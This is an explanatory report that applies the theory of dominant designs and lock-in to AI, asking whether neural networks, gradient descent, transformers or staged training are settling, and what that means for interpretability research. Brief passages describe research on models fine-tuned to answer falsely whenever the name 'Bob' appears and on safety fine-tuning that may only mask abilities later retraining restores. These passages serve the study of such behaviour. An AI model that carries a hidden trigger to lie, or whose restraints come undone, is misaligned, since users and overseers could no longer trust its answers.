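# Nested design hierarchies and which level of an AI system would lock in

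## Dominant designs and the core and peripheral parts of a product

In many industries, firms first sell widely different versions of a new product and then converge on one of them. After that, some parts of the product stay fixed while others keep changing. It is unclear whether AI systems are converging in this way and, if so, at what level: neural networks in general, gradient descent, the transformer, or pretraining followed by post-training. The theory comes from studies of manufactured goods such as cars, glass and disk drives, so applying it to AI is an inference that its founders did not make.

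A dominant design is the set of choices for a product's core components that most designs in its class share. The car is the standard example. Around 1900, buyers could choose petrol, steam or electric engines, steering wheels or tillers, and metal or wooden bodies. A few decades later, nearly every car had a petrol engine, a steering wheel and a metal body. To apply the definition, researchers must decide which components are core and which products belong to the class, and much of the theory is about how to do this.

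William Abernathy and James Utterback, two scholars of industrial innovation, introduced the idea of a dominant design in 1978, drawing on the history of the car industry. They divided the development of a product into three phases, which Utterback later restated in *Innovation and Industrial Evolution in Manufacturing Industries*. In the fluid phase, a few producers sell something crude, expensive and unreliable that does a job some users badly want done. Nobody is sure yet what the product ought to be good at. Factories rely on general-purpose equipment and skilled labour, so changing the design costs little. By the transitional phase, users have learned what the product is for, at least one design is stable enough to make in volume, and the big changes shift from the product to the process of making it. A dominant design marks the start of the specific phase, in which most products on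 sale are much alike, firms compete on cost, and special-purpose machinery makes the factory efficient but hard to alter. Utterback's examples of dominant designs include the sealed refrigeration unit in household refrigerators and the standardised diesel locomotive.

Abernathy saw the dominant design as a synthesis of features that earlier products had introduced separately, rather than a single brilliant invention, as Murmann and Frenken (2006) recount in *Toward a systematic framework for research on dominant designs*. The hard disk drive is a good example. Christensen, Suárez and Utterback (1996), in *Strategies for Survival in Fast-Changing Industries*, traced its dominant design to four innovations: a sealed housing for the whole drive (IBM's "Winchester" architecture of 1973), a flat motor under the spindle, a particular kind of motor for moving the heads that read the disk, and control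 electronics inside the drive. Four firms contributed these innovations, and a fifth, Maxtor, announced the first drive with all four in 1983. The Winchester housing appeared in 1 per cent of new drives in 1975, 12 per cent in 1980 and 88 per cent in 1985. By 1990, 98 per cent of drives had all four features.

In their 1990 article, Anderson and Tushman gave a measurable definition of a dominant design. It is a single configuration, or a narrow range of configurations, that accounts for over 50 per cent of new product sales or new process installations and holds a 50 per cent share for at least four years. They studied cement from 1888, glass from 1893 and minicomputers from 1958, and found that a single standard generally followed each technical breakthrough where patents were not a significant factor. The breakthrough itself never became the standard, and the standard lagged behind the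 best technology of its day. Most of the technical progress they observed came in the unsettled years before a standard emerged. In a young industry, the four-year rule means that a design that took over the market three years ago does not yet count as dominant, even if it accounts for all new sales.

### Dominance and lock-in

A design is locked in when it is hard to leave even if a better one exists. A design can hold most of the market for decades without being locked in. The best-known case of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard, whose layout the economic historian Paul David traced in 1985 to early engineering decisions that seemed unremarkable at the time. The economist W. Brian Arthur then used a formal model to show how minor early choices can become hard to reverse. *What's the tally?*, a review of research on dominant designs and platforms by Sobota, Ortt and colleagues, treats both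 as accounts of path dependence, in which past accidents constrain the present design.

Increasing returns drive the process, meaning that a design is worth more to the next user when more people already use it. Suppose, for illustration, that design A is worth 10 to a user on its own, design B is worth 12, and each gains 1 in value for every thousand people already using it. If A happens to get more than two thousand users ahead, every newcomer does better by choosing A, and the lead grows. All of them would have been better off if everyone had started with B, but no user can fix this by switching alone.

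Not every dominant design gets its position this way. Murmann and Frenken count five explanations in the literature. A design may be the best compromise among the things users want, so that rivals have to copy it. It may have taken an early lead and then benefited from the low unit costs of mass production. It may have network effects, becoming more useful to each owner as more people own one, as fax machines do. A firm may have made it dominant through strategy, as JVC did when it licensed its VHS video format widely and beat Sony's Betamax, which had reached the market first. Or firms, governments and other interested parties may have negotiated which design to adopt, as happened with nuclear power stations and radio transmitters. Sobota and colleagues found no consensus on the cause, and they note that network effects are not necessary, since buyers may settle on a design because it offers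 more performance for its price.

A better design should fairly soon displace one that firms use only because it is the best compromise available, but it may fail if their customers, suppliers and machinery all depend on the existing design. Production has this kind of lock-in in Utterback's specific phase, when equipment is so specialised that a new design must offer a large gain to repay the cost of change, while the available gains are usually small. High market share is therefore good evidence that a design is dominant but weak evidence that it is locked in. Showing lock-in requires some measure of the cost of switching and preferably an example of a better design that failed to spread.

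Some dominant designs have also been temporary. Murmann and Frenken's survey of the empirical work includes a 1999 study of four product classes by Frenken, Saviotti and Trommetter, which found that helicopters and microcomputers grew more uniform over time. Aircraft had a dominant design only from 1933 to 1942, and motorcycles only from 1937 to 1949. Variety then increased again as these products came to serve a wider range of uses. Christensen and colleagues likewise did not claim that the disk-drive design of the 1980s was permanent.

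### A product as a hierarchy of parts

Products have parts within parts, so anyone who says a design has settled has to say which part has settled. Herbert Simon, the economist and theorist of organisations, argued in 1962 that complex systems are usually nested hierarchies, in which subsystems consist of smaller subsystems, down to basic components. Most technical systems are "nearly decomposable", which means that parts interact often within a subsystem and only rarely across subsystems. The pistons and valves of a car engine, for example, act on one another many times a second but have little to do with the seats, so engineers can improve the engine and the seats in parallel.

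But the system is only nearly decomposable. Some interactions cross the boundaries between its parts, and these make change difficult. Murmann and Frenken cite computational experiments in which innovations in a highly interdependent system were less likely to succeed when more parts were changed at once. They also note that a cheaper or better component may go unused because it does not fit the rest of the system. So designers tend to change one part, see what the change has disrupted, and work on that next.

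*The interaction of design hierarchies and market concepts in technological evolution* (Clark, 1985) uses the same picture to explain the order in which an industry solves its problems. Within each functional domain of a product, such as the engine of a car, one choice sits at the top and sets the conditions that all the others must meet. Clark calls this choice a core concept. In engines it was the choice of fuel and of how to turn fuel into motion. Steam and electric cars were more reliable before 1900, but by 1902 the petrol engine had largely established its dominance, and engineers then had to work out how to start it, how many cylinders to use and where to put the valves. Had the electric car won, they would have worked on battery chemistry and motors instead. Similarly, transistor manufacturers in the 1950s had several ways of adding impurities to silicon or germanium. Once diffusion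 of vaporised impurities prevailed, they turned to controlling the vapours and to the photographic masks that determined where the impurities went.

In Clark's account, technical logic determined only part of the order. American car makers concentrated on engines first and on transmissions mainly in the 1930s, although the scientific and engineering principles behind that decade's semi-automatic transmissions were available by 1920. Clark explains this by arguing that buyers, too, work from general concepts to particular ones. People comparing a "horseless carriage" with a carriage and horse cared first about the engine, because it replaced the horse. A part can therefore rank high because customers are focused on it at the time, and it may lose that rank when their needs change.

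A design also includes the way its components fit together. Henderson and Clark (1990), in *Architectural Innovation*, distinguished the core concepts inside a product's components from its architecture, the way the components link together, and sorted innovations by which of the two they change. For a maker of large electric ceiling fans, a better blade is an incremental innovation because it keeps both the concepts and the links. A portable fan is an architectural innovation because it puts much the same blade, motor and controls in a new arrangement. Central air conditioning is a radical innovation because it replaces both the concepts and the links. A modular innovation puts a new concept into an old arrangement, and their example is a telephone with a digital dialling device in place of an analog one. Henderson and Clark treated these distinctions as matters of degree. For them, a dominant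 design includes both an architecture and a set of core concepts, and once it is established, engineers stop revisiting the basic choices each time they develop a new model.

Architectural change can look minor and still do great damage to an established firm. Xerox invented the core technologies of the plain-paper copier, but in the mid-1970s rivals brought out smaller and more reliable copiers whose components had changed little. Xerox took almost eight years to respond and lost half its market share in that time.

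A technology cycle is a round of variation, selection of a dominant design and gradual improvement, which a new breakthrough can start again. Anderson and Tushman had described such cycles for whole products and some major parts. In *Dominant Designs, Technology Cycles, and Organizational Outcomes* (1998), Tushman and Murmann complained of confusion over the basic concepts and responded by arguing that cycles run at every level of the nested hierarchy. In one of their cases, the watch, quartz movements came to dominate tuning-fork and escapement movements, which was a revolution for movement makers but changed rather little for strap makers. The same event can thus be radical at one level and incremental at the level above.

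Murmann and Frenken built their model on this work and added a distinction between two kinds of hierarchy. The hierarchy of inclusion shows which parts contain which. An aeroplane contains wings, which contain flaps, which contain a lattice, a skin and rivets. The hierarchy of control shows which parts govern how the others interact, as an operating system does in a computer or the brain does in a body. A part's place in one hierarchy does not determine its place in the other. An operating system, for example, is only one of a computer's many parts, but nearly all the others have to work through it.

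They also needed a rule for deciding which products to compare, since a design can dominate only within some class. They grouped products by operational principle, a term from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi for the basic way in which a product's parts work together to do its job. In 1809 George Cayley proposed replacing flapping wings, which had to supply both lift and thrust, with a rigid wing for lift and a separate source of power for thrust. Every aeroplane since has worked on that principle. A helicopter gets lift and thrust from a single rotor, and a rocket needs neither wings nor propellers, so the three belong to separate classes even though all three carry people through the air. The same test applies to the subsystems one level down within a class. Aeroplanes divide into propeller and jet aircraft, and propeller aircraft divide into those with piston engines and those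 with turbines.

Whether a dominant design exists also depends on how finely one describes the design, which Murmann and Frenken call granularity. Abernathy found that the internal combustion engine became dominant in 1902 and the V-8 engine in the 1930s. These findings do not conflict, because they describe the same object at different levels of detail. A detailed enough description makes every product unique, while a coarse enough one makes all products alike. The time interval matters too, since nothing changes within a millisecond and hardly any technology stays the same for a thousand years. Murmann and Frenken conclude that dominant designs exist only at intermediate granularity. They ask researchers to state what one level finer and one level coarser would look like, and what time interval they are using. Otherwise, two people can agree on every fact about an industry and still disagree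 about whether it has settled on a design.

### Pleiotropy and the core

Aircraft will never all share the same design for every component, so a dominant design cannot require complete uniformity. Looking at a single component doesn't help, because it has parts of its own and the same problem arises with those parts. To identify the core components, Murmann and Frenken borrow the concept of pleiotropy from biology, where a gene's pleiotropy is the number of traits it affects. They treat a product's components as its genes and the services it gives users, such as speed or safety, as its traits. A component's pleiotropy is then the number of the product's functions that change when the component changes. Core components have high pleiotropy and peripheral components have low pleiotropy.

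They illustrate this with a matrix of 12 components and 9 functions. Component 1 affects all nine functions, component 2 affects five, and each of the other ten affects one or two. Component 1 is an interface, a standard for how the other components connect, and it divides them into two groups. Once designers have fixed it, they can work on functions 1 to 5 through components 2 to 8, and on functions 6 to 9 through components 9 to 12, without changes in one group affecting the other.

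A toy calculation, which is not Murmann and Frenken's own, illustrates the difference. Suppose that changing a component gives each function it affects an even chance of getting better or worse, independently of the others. A change to a component of pleiotropy 1 then has a 1 in 2 chance of doing no harm. For the component of pleiotropy 5, all five functions have to improve, so the chance is (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32. For the interface, with pleiotropy 9, it is (1/2)⁹, or 1 in 512.

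These figures assume a strict standard of success, but users may accept losses in some functions if they gain in more of them. By that looser standard, and still with even odds, a change to the interface succeeds half the time, as often as a change to the component of pleiotropy 1. High pleiotropy is again a disadvantage if the present design is already well tuned, so that a change is more likely to hurt a function than to help it. With one chance in four of improving each function, a change at pleiotropy 1 succeeds 25 per cent of the time, while a change at pleiotropy 9 improves a majority of its functions only about 5 per cent of the time. Murmann and Frenken state their claim in terms of net performance and rely on a formal proof by the theoretical biologist Lee Altenberg. The toy version suggests that the claim should hold better for mature products than for young ones, which nobody has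 tuned yet.

If interfaces can be core components, an industry may have a dominant design even when every module in the product comes in a hundred varieties, so long as most producers use the same interface between the modules. Murmann and Frenken point to the IBM System/360 family of computers, in which the components of highest pleiotropy were the technical interfaces that set the compatibility requirements for everything else. A search for the core that considers only modules could therefore overlook the most stable part of the system.

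Their other worked example shows what designers gain when the core settles. It uses a 1992 reconstruction by Bradshaw of the choices open to early glider builders such as the Wright brothers. Builders had tried anything from 1 to 80 wings, with 3 wing configurations, 3 placements and 3 angles. They had also tried 5 degrees of wing curvature, 20 wingspans, 5 wing widths from front to back, 4 shapes and 3 positions for the tail. The number of possible gliders is the product of these:

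80 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 20 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 12,960,000

If builders agree on the first four dimensions, only the last five remain open. That leaves 5 × 20 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 6,000 possible designs, a reduction by a factor of 2,160. At one design a day, trying them all would take about 16 years instead of about 35,000.

The large total overstates the number of possible designs, since it includes impossibilities such as a triplane with one wing. The calculation also does not show which dimensions are core. Murmann and Frenken assume that the first four have become standard, and most of the reduction comes from fixing the number of wings, which has 80 options. That figure reflects how many variants people had tried, not how many functions the choice affects. The example does show why engineers may welcome a settled core even when they doubt that it is the best one, because agreement makes the remaining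 search feasible.

Murmann and Frenken say a dominant design exists when the majority of designs in a class use the same technologies for their high-pleiotropy components. They don't insist on a strict majority. A researcher may set a lower threshold (they mention values from 50 down to 20 per cent) or use a continuous measure of variety such as entropy. They think it best to describe a design as more or less dominant in an industry at a given time. One drawback is that a 20 per cent threshold could in principle admit five dominant designs at once. They ask researchers to report the measure, industries and regions they used, without which a claim of dominance is hard to check.

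### What the model predicts

Murmann and Frenken expect that core components will sometimes change, but that such a change will rarely succeed on its own. A new core component will often make the product worse at first, and it needs many accompanying changes in other components, and perhaps a new architecture, before it improves the product. This is why, they argue, such substitutions take so much time and effort, and why each successful one starts a new technology cycle at its level. The biological analogy is weakest here because mutations are random, while engineers can foresee some of the side effects of a change and prepare the accompanying changes in advance. Core substitutions should therefore be more common in technology than the odds of random change imply.

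Once a dominant design has emerged, work should move from the core of the product to its periphery, as it did when car makers turned to lamps, belts and seats after settling on the petrol engine. Work should also move from higher levels of the hierarchy to lower ones, because engineers who expect a core component to stay in place for a long time have reason to improve its parts, such as the engine's pistons and fuel inlets. Progress can therefore be very rapid after a design has settled, so the speed of improvement alone does not show whether it has settled. In disk drives, for example, component innovation remained very fast within the settled architecture. Disks shrank from 14 inches across in 1973 to 1.8 inches in 1996, and recording heads changed repeatedly.

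A higher level can have a dominant design even when no design dominates below it, because most producers can combine their subsystems in the same way while the subsystems themselves differ from firm to firm. Turnover among companies may also differ between levels. For example, there was little turnover among makers of flight simulators from one product generation to the next, while many of their suppliers came and went. An observer therefore cannot conclude that a level is unsettled because designs vary at the level below, or that lower levels are uniform because the top one is.

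To test these predictions, one has to identify the core without looking at which parts have stayed the same. Otherwise, the claim that core parts are hard to replace is circular. Pleiotropy could provide an independent measure, since one can in principle count the functions that a change affects before knowing whether the change will catch on. But the count depends on how one divides the product into components and functions, and a different division may give a different ranking.

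Theorists also disagree about whether anyone can recognise a dominant design before it becomes dominant. Anderson and Tushman held that it is visible only in retrospect, which fits their definition, since nobody can verify four years of market share in advance. Murmann and Frenken contrast this with the view of Utterback and Fernando Suárez, who did not restrict recognition to hindsight. Utterback also reports George White's 1978 proposal that a future dominant design will usually show several of four qualities early on: it lifts a basic technical constraint without imposing a strict new one, it raises the value of potential improvements in other parts of the product, it opens new markets, and it builds on existing operations instead of replacing them. An engineer can look for these qualities before one design becomes dominant, though two rival designs may well show them at the same time.

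The history of the disk drive gives some support to the sceptics. Most early drives moved their heads with a voice-coil motor, which travels smoothly to any position. In 1978 Shugart Associates introduced a cheaper stepper motor, which moves in fixed jumps, and by 1982 stepper motors were in 42 per cent of new drives. A forecaster that year could reasonably have expected them to prevail. But disks expand and contract with temperature, and a stepper motor cannot follow a track that has shifted, so makers who used one had to leave wide gaps between tracks, which limited how much data a disk could hold. As demand for storage grew, makers returned to the voice coil, and by 1987 the vast majority of new drives used it.

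## The four candidates and where they sit in an AI system

Applying this theory to AI requires knowing how developers build a language model, because the four candidates play different roles in that work.

### Neural networks and gradient descent

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters or weights. It takes in a list of numbers, which may stand for pixels or words, and passes them through a series of layers. A simple layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and applies an activation function to each sum. One common activation function replaces every negative value with zero. Without a nonlinear function like this, a hundred layers could do no more than one, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. Large language models have billions of weights, and nobody sets them by hand. *Understanding AI from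 the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how networks work internally, points out that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

Gradient descent is the usual way to find the weights. Developers choose a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. They compute its gradient, which gives the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and then move every weight a small step downhill:

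new weights = old weights − η × gradient of the loss

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. Suppose a network has a single weight w and predicts w × x. The right output for x = 2 is 6. With w = 1 the prediction is 2 and the squared error is 16. The slope is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16, so with a learning rate of 0.05 the weight rises by 0.8 to 1.8. The prediction becomes 3.6 and the error falls to 5.76. Training a large model repeats this for billions of weights over many small batches of data. An algorithm called backpropagation computes the whole gradient in one backward pass. It requires that a small change in any weight have a small, calculable effect on the output.

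The optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into steps. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) starts from plain gradient descent and moves on to Adam, AdamW and Muon, which all still follow the gradient. Adam adapts the step for each weight using running averages of its past gradients, AdamW also shrinks the weights slightly at every step, and Muon works on whole matrices of weights at once.

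### The transformer

The transformer is a kind of neural network that Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017. In a language model, a tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately.

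For every position, attention computes a query, a key and a value, each of them a vector. It compares the query with the keys of other positions and uses the results to mix their values:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values of all the positions, and d is the length of a key. Dividing by √d stops the scores from growing with the length of the vectors. The softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so the weights for each position are positive and add up to 1. If the scaled scores for three tokens are 2, 1 and 0, the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the output is the three values mixed in those proportions. In most language models, each position draws only on itself and earlier positions. These models run many of these operations, called heads, in parallel.

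Attention is the token mixer of a standard transformer. It takes a lot of computation and memory on long texts, since doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of pairs to compare, and the model has to keep the keys and values of every earlier token while it generates text. Mamba and RWKV, two rival architectures, instead update a summary of fixed size as they read. Their memory use does not grow with the text, but the summary has to hold everything that may be needed later.

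The feed-forward block is a small neural network of its own. In its basic form it computes

FFN(x) = W₂ φ(W₁x)

where W₁ and W₂ are matrices of weights and φ is the activation function. The first matrix expands the vector and the second shrinks it again. Orion-14B, a model described by Yang, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Preserving LLM Architecture Standardization*, has 40 layers, with 5,120 numbers per position, and its feed-forward blocks expand these to 15,360 and bring them back. Many recent models use a mixture of experts instead. They have several smaller feed-forward networks in each layer, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Barez and colleagues give examples with 8 experts and with 256 or more.

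A residual connection carries the input of each block past the block and adds it to the output:

h(ℓ+1) = h(ℓ) + F(h(ℓ))

Here h(ℓ) is the vector at one position before block ℓ, and F is whatever the block computes. Each block adds its result to a running total called the residual stream. This addition also gives gradients a direct path back through the network, and very deep networks are hard to train without one.

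Normalisation keeps the numbers in the stream at a steady scale. The original transformer used LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean μ of a vector a, divides by its standard deviation σ, and applies a learned weight γ and bias β to each entry. Many newer models use RMSNorm, which skips the mean and the bias and divides by the root mean square:

LayerNorm: (aᵢ − μ)/σ × γᵢ + βᵢ

RMSNorm: aᵢ/RMS(a) × θᵢ

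The original transformer normalised after each addition, whereas almost all recent transformers normalise the input to each block (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024, *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*). After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a probability for every possible next token.

### Pretraining and post-training

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.25 gives a loss of 1.39, and a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69. The resulting model continues text well but doesn't reliably answer questions or follow instructions.

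Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour and skills. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score may come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Both methods normally use gradient descent, as pretraining does. These stages can be divided further. Roitman, for example, lists a "mid-training" stage that prepares a pretrained model for reinforcement learning.

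### Why the candidates do not form one ladder

Neural networks and transformers can be arranged from general to specific, because every transformer is a neural network, just as every V-8 is an internal combustion engine. Going from the first to the second only adds detail to the description, so for these two candidates it makes sense to ask how specific the fixed part of the design is.

The step from the transformer to the attention layer is different because an attention layer is a part of a transformer, not a kind of transformer. This changes the unit of analysis, the thing whose designs one compares. Murmann and Frenken distinguish parts from kinds and ask researchers to fix the unit by naming the levels above and below it. They found that earlier studies had sometimes switched levels. For instance, Utterback and Suarez wrote about dominant designs for cars and television sets but located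 them in parts, the all-steel closed body and the all-glass 21-inch tube.

Gradient descent and the training sequence belong to production. Someone who downloads a model's weights gets a neural network, usually a transformer, but not the optimiser used to train it.

| Candidate | Product or process | Coarser description | Finer description | Some of its parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | Product | Any model that learns from data | Transformer, convolutional network | Layers, weights |
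| Transformer | Product | Deep network for sequences | Decoder-only model with rotary positions, RMSNorm and SwiGLU | Attention, feed-forward block, residual connection |
| Gradient descent | Process | Any automatic search for weights | AdamW, Muon | Gradient computation, step rule |
| Pretraining, then post-training | Process | Any training in stages | Text prediction, supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | The stages, their data and their losses |

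Yang and colleagues describe the transformer in finer detail, as the template that the Llama and Qwen2.5 models share. This template includes rotary positions, which encode word order, and SwiGLU, an activation function. Yang and colleagues call the template dominant, although they do not use the theory of dominant designs.

Anderson and Tushman's definition of a dominant design covers processes as well as products, and Murmann and Frenken's survey includes the planar process, a way of making transistors, among its examples. Gradient descent could dominate as a training method, so one would measure its share of training runs rather than models on sale. In Abernathy and Utterback's phases, the product settles before the process. The order seems reversed for neural networks, since researchers trained them by gradient descent in the 1980s, some thirty years before the transformer.

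These differences determine whether evidence for one candidate also supports another. Transformers are neural networks, so evidence that nearly all leading models are transformers also supports the claim that nearly all are neural networks, but evidence for the more general claim doesn't establish the specific one. When one candidate is part of another, a claim about either doesn't settle the claim about the other. Hybrid models keep attention in some layers and use a token mixer that needs less compute in the rest, so whether they are still transformers is partly a matter of definition. When Paulo and colleagues chose models to contrast with transformers, they left out StripedHyena 7B because some of its blocks use attention.

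Neural networks and gradient descent could also be used without each other. Gradient descent trains simpler models, such as logistic regression, and evolutionary search can train small neural networks without gradients. In practice, the two are usually used together because gradient descent can train networks with billions of weights. But it also restricts which networks developers can build, since they have to be able to compute useful gradients through them.

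### A pleiotropy matrix for a language model

The matrix below shows each component's pleiotropy by marking the functions it affects. The marks are this report's own estimates, not measurements or findings from the works named here. A filled circle means that a developer would probably notice a change in the function if the component were replaced with a known alternative and a new model were trained with everything else kept as similar as possible. An open circle marks a doubtful case. Only direct effects count, because a bad enough change to any component would ruin the whole model.

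| Function | Optimiser | Token mixer | Residual connection | Activation function | Position encoding | Tokeniser | Post-training method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality for a given compute budget | ● | ● | ● | ● | ○ | ● | ● |
| Training stability | ● | ○ | ● | | | | ○ |
| Recall over long inputs | | ● | | | ● | ○ | |
| Serving cost | | ● | | | | ● | ● |
| Ease of post-training | ○ | ○ | | | | | ● |
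| **Estimated pleiotropy** | 2–3 | 3–5 | 2 | 1 | 1–2 | 2–3 | 3–4 |

A different optimiser changes how fast the loss falls and how often training runs fail, but the finished model costs the same to serve. It may also affect post-training, which uses its own optimiser. The token mixer has clear marks for quality, recall and serving cost, because a model with a fixed-size summary is cheaper to run on long texts but may lose details from them. Its mark for stability is doubtful. Attention scores can grow until the softmax puts nearly all its weight on one position, and a recurrent mixer's state can fade or explode, but developers have remedies for both problems. Cheaper generation also makes reinforcement learning cheaper, though the mark for serving cost partly covers this. For simple fine-tuning the difference is probably small, since Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned Mamba, RWKV and a transformer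 on the same chat dataset.

Removing the residual connection would make a deep network harder to train and worse for the same compute, and would save almost nothing when the model is used. A new activation function mainly affects quality. Position encoding matters most on texts longer than those the model saw in training, and its effect on quality at ordinary lengths is less certain. The tokeniser determines how many tokens a text takes up, which directly affects serving cost and may affect how much text a model can use. Post-training methods change the skills a model gains from a given budget, and those that teach it to reason at length raise the cost of each answer. Some forms of reinforcement learning are also less stable than others.

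The totals depend on the choice of rows. Nearly every component has a mark for quality, so that row hardly separates them. The post-training method gets its mark for ease of post-training almost by definition. Murmann and Frenken's functions are services to the user, whereas training stability and ease of post-training matter mostly to the developer. Without those two rows, the token mixer still has the most clear marks, with three, while the tokeniser and the post-training method have two each. That lead is the most reliable result in the matrix, but the exact numbers are not very reliable.

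The residual connection shows a limit of the method. It affects only two of the five functions, but it is the interface between all the attention and feed-forward blocks, which each read from the residual stream and add to it. It would rank near the top in a design structure matrix, which Baldwin and Clark used to record how components depend on one another. Murmann and Frenken say that the two kinds of matrix overlap considerably but that neither can be derived from the other.

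Pleiotropy also depends on how broadly a component is defined. Replacing AdamW with Muon might affect two functions, while replacing gradient descent with a method that uses no gradients would affect more and could rule out current architectures. A finished model can be hard to convert even when the component being replaced has low pleiotropy. The activation function has the lowest count in the matrix, yet Yang and colleagues argue that no unit-by-unit conversion exists from GeLU, an older activation function, to SwiGLU. A developer starting a new model can choose either.

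### What each level would reveal about later systems

Findings about present models carry over to later ones only if the later ones keep whatever the findings depend on. Induction heads are an example. When a text contains A followed by B, and A then appears again, a pair of attention heads can predict that B will follow. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention mechanisms, notes that many such circuits recur in transformers of different sizes and from different training runs. If developers stopped using attention, later models would have no induction heads, though they might still complete the pattern in another way.

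Paulo and colleagues tested whether methods from transformer research work on other architectures, using Mamba and RWKV models with up to 7 billion parameters. They first tried steering, which means averaging the difference in a model's internal activity between examples of a behaviour and examples of its opposite, then adding that average to the model's activity as it runs. Steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba model, compared with 0.2 in a similar transformer. It had little effect on some behaviours, such as sycophancy, in either model.

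The second method was the tuned lens, a small trained map for each layer that shows which token the model would predict if it stopped there. The predictions improved steadily with depth, as they do in transformers. For the third test, the researchers fine-tuned models to answer wrongly whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the models' internal activity in prompts about "Alice". On harder questions about Bob, one kind of probe scored 0.76 in Mamba and 0.69 in the transformer at picking out the true answers, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

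All of these methods use the residual stream, which Mamba and RWKV share with transformers. Paulo and colleagues explain that the tuned lens needs only residual blocks that normalise their inputs. The methods' success therefore suggests that some findings depend on a level between "neural network" and "transformer", which is not among the four candidates. Paulo and colleagues did not test circuits, where dependence on attention should be strongest.

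Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, compared a small Mamba model with Pythia-160M, a transformer trained on the same text. They broke each model's internal activity into features, patterns that often have a recognisable meaning, and matched each Pythia feature to the most similar one in Mamba. The average correlation was 0.74, just below the 0.76 between two Pythia models that differed only in their random starting point and the order of their training data. When they compared individual neurons, they found almost no similarity.

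They also found that Mamba completes the A-B pattern without attention heads. One of its layers merges A and B through a short convolution, a weighted mix of neighbouring positions, and stores the result one position later than a transformer would. Mamba therefore runs the same algorithm on different parts. A researcher could have predicted its behaviour from a description of the algorithm as storing and retrieving pairs, but not from one in terms of heads. The models were small, and their shared training data could explain much of the similarity.

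Later evidence is mixed. Nagaraj and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, classed 99.98 per cent of a Mamba model's features as aligned with a transformer's. But they chose the threshold after seeing the scores and had no comparison with random pairs, and even the best match scored only 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports differences even among transformers. Intervening on the most influential single head changed 43 to 63 per cent of answers in models with standard multi-head attention, but 20 per cent in models with grouped-query attention, in which several heads share keys and values. A forecast that the transformer will persist may therefore be too coarse for someone who studies individual heads.

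A finding about what gradient training favours would still hold if the token mixer changed. In a modest example, Yang and colleagues expected the vectors entering normalisation layers to have a mean close to zero, because AdamW shrinks weights and this should push the mean towards zero. They confirmed this in three models from different developers, but all three were transformers, so the finding has yet to be tested on other architectures. If their explanation is right, the finding also depends on the optimiser and might not hold under one that does not shrink weights.

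Some researchers cited by Barez and colleagues argue that safety fine-tuning restrains a pretrained model's abilities without removing them, and that later fine-tuning on unrelated tasks can bring those abilities back. Other researchers filtered material about biological threats out of the pretraining data, and their 6.9-billion-parameter models still resisted learning it after 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of such material. This contrast is useful to developers who build abilities first and restrain them afterward. If they trained both together from the start, they would have to test again whether the restraint is as shallow.

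Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, made an early bet on a level in November 2016, the year before the transformer appeared, though he did not write about dominant designs. He put the chance that people would build "prosaic" AI, a system that could replicate human behaviour without any qualitatively new idea about how intelligence works, at more than 10 per cent. He expected such a system to come from known learning algorithms with a great deal of data and computation. Nobody had a ready way to make these algorithms pursue human wishes instead of an easily measured reward, so he argued that alignment research should make this problem a priority.

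Christiano argued for starting early because the alignment proposals of the time depended only weakly on details such as architecture and optimiser. Where the details did matter, he argued that knowing them in advance would help only to a limited extent. If the most likely option had a 25 per cent chance, researchers who assumed that option would be right a quarter of the time, so knowing the answer could make their work at most four times as effective. Some researchers replied that aligning prosaic AI was probably infeasible. Christiano thought the evidence for this was weak, and said that proving it would be valuable because people would then know they had to coordinate to avoid building such systems.

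This argument assumed no particular architecture, so the arrival of the transformer did not undermine it. Christiano's narrower expectation, that reinforcement learning was the most likely way to train a superhuman system of this kind, held up less well, because developers now begin with text prediction and add reinforcement learning later. His general argument was less likely to be proved wrong, but it supported fewer specific predictions. It gave reason to worry about badly chosen rewards but no guidance on where in a network to look for a deceptive plan. Research on attention heads can offer that kind of detail, but it may become obsolete when the token mixer changes.

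## The view that neural networks and gradient descent are fixed

Christiano's bet left the architecture open, and so does a more recent prediction by Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher. In the October 2025 podcast episode *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether AI would still use something like a transformer in ten years. Karpathy noted that in 2015 most researchers used convolutional networks and the transformer did not exist. He expected similar changes over the next decade but thought the basic principle would survive: "It's probably still a giant neural network trained with gradient descent."

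Karpathy also described rebuilding a network that Yann LeCun trained in 1989 to read handwritten digits. It was the first network Karpathy knew of that learned by gradient descent in the modern way. Using algorithms developed over the next 33 years, he halved its error. To reduce the error further, he needed ten times as much data and much longer training. Over those three decades, researchers had improved this kind of system without replacing its basic principle.

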